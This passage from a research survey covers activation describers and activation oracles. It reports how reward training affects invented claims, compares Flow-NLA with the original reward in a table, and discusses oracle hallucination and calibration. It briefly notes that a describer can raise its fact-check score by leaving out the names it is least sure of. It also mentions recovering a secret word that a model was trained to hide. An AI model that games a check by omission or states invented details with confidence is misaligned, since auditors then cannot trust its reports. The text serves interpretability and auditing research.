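The fact-checking score more than tripled with no loss of reconstruction. Ten language-model judges preferred the new describer's output 83.6% of the time, but had preferred the output of ordinary reinforcement learning over the warm start's only 54.5% of the time. The result suggests that many of the false names were unnecessary because the describer could convey the same information with names from the text. As with other claim checks, the added reward favors the more accurate description when the main reward scores two descriptions equally.

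The evidence comes from one forum post about one model. Because the check looks for exact matches, it rejects a correct name in a different form and accepts a real name in a false sentence. For example, if Jake received a letter, "Jake wrote the letter" passes. A describer can also raise its score by leaving out the names it is least sure of. The post compares the describer only with its own starting point, so another 800 steps with the ordinary reward might have improved reconstruction more.

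### Does training add inventions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, while plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds in the study of Qwen2.5-7B. In the newest replication, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues reran Anthropic's method on three open models and checked the descriptions throughout training. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or failed to support rose in all three models, even as the descriptions became more useful to a separate reader answering questions from them.

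Some of the fabricated details resemble the truth. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three conflicting names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, and the last two have endings similar to the real one.

Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward. The original reward increases only if a description improves the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Learning that it points either east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two cancel out, so the best single guess doesn't improve. The original reward therefore gives no credit for a true but partial statement like this.

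Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards the describer for how well the description helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted late in training.

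| Target model | Anthropic's public describer | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, though most claims still lacked support. The descriptions were about as useful as with the original reward. Describers trained with either reward had the same kind of warm start and KL penalty, so the reward probably affects how much they invent. But Lek and colleagues caution that other differences limit this conclusion, and that their reward can still favour unsupported wording.

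Several differences could explain why Anthropic's rate stayed flat. Its describers were copies of Claude models, which are probably better at reading activations than the small open models. The studies also used different judges and definitions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted false claims, the Qwen2.5-7B study gave partial credit, and Lek and colleagues counted any claim without support.

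A change in the kinds of claims a describer makes could also affect its overall accuracy. Suppose it is right about themes 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time, and training changes neither rate. If its claims shift from half themes and half details to one-quarter themes and three-quarters details, its overall accuracy falls from 44% to 34%. If training encourages specifics, as the name-swapping results suggest, this shift alone can lower overall accuracy.

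To settle the question, researchers could use one judge to score saved versions of all these describers, including Anthropic's Claude ones, and report the number of true and false claims of each kind. They would also need a comparison run with the rewards shuffled among descriptions of the same activation. If invented claims increased only with the real rewards, we could attribute the increase to what the reward favours rather than to further training in general.

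### Describers that answer questions

Another kind of describer answers specific questions about an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such describers on examples with known answers and tests them on tasks such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. This training directly rewards correct answers, but it needs examples where researchers already know what the activation should contain.

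Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several of these models and found that they also hallucinated confidently. Rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. The researchers found the hallucinations harder to interpret than those in open-ended descriptions, because the question suggests what to make up. An unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than one that follows the question "Is the user Russian?"

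*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems of current oracles. Its training changes made the oracles noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

Oracles' hedges are not much help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites earlier findings that a simple probe of a language model's activations can predict whether its answer is correct, while the model's written confidence reveals almost nothing. The paper finds the same problem in oracles, so an auditor may learn more about how far to trust an oracle's answer by probing the oracle than by reading its hedges.
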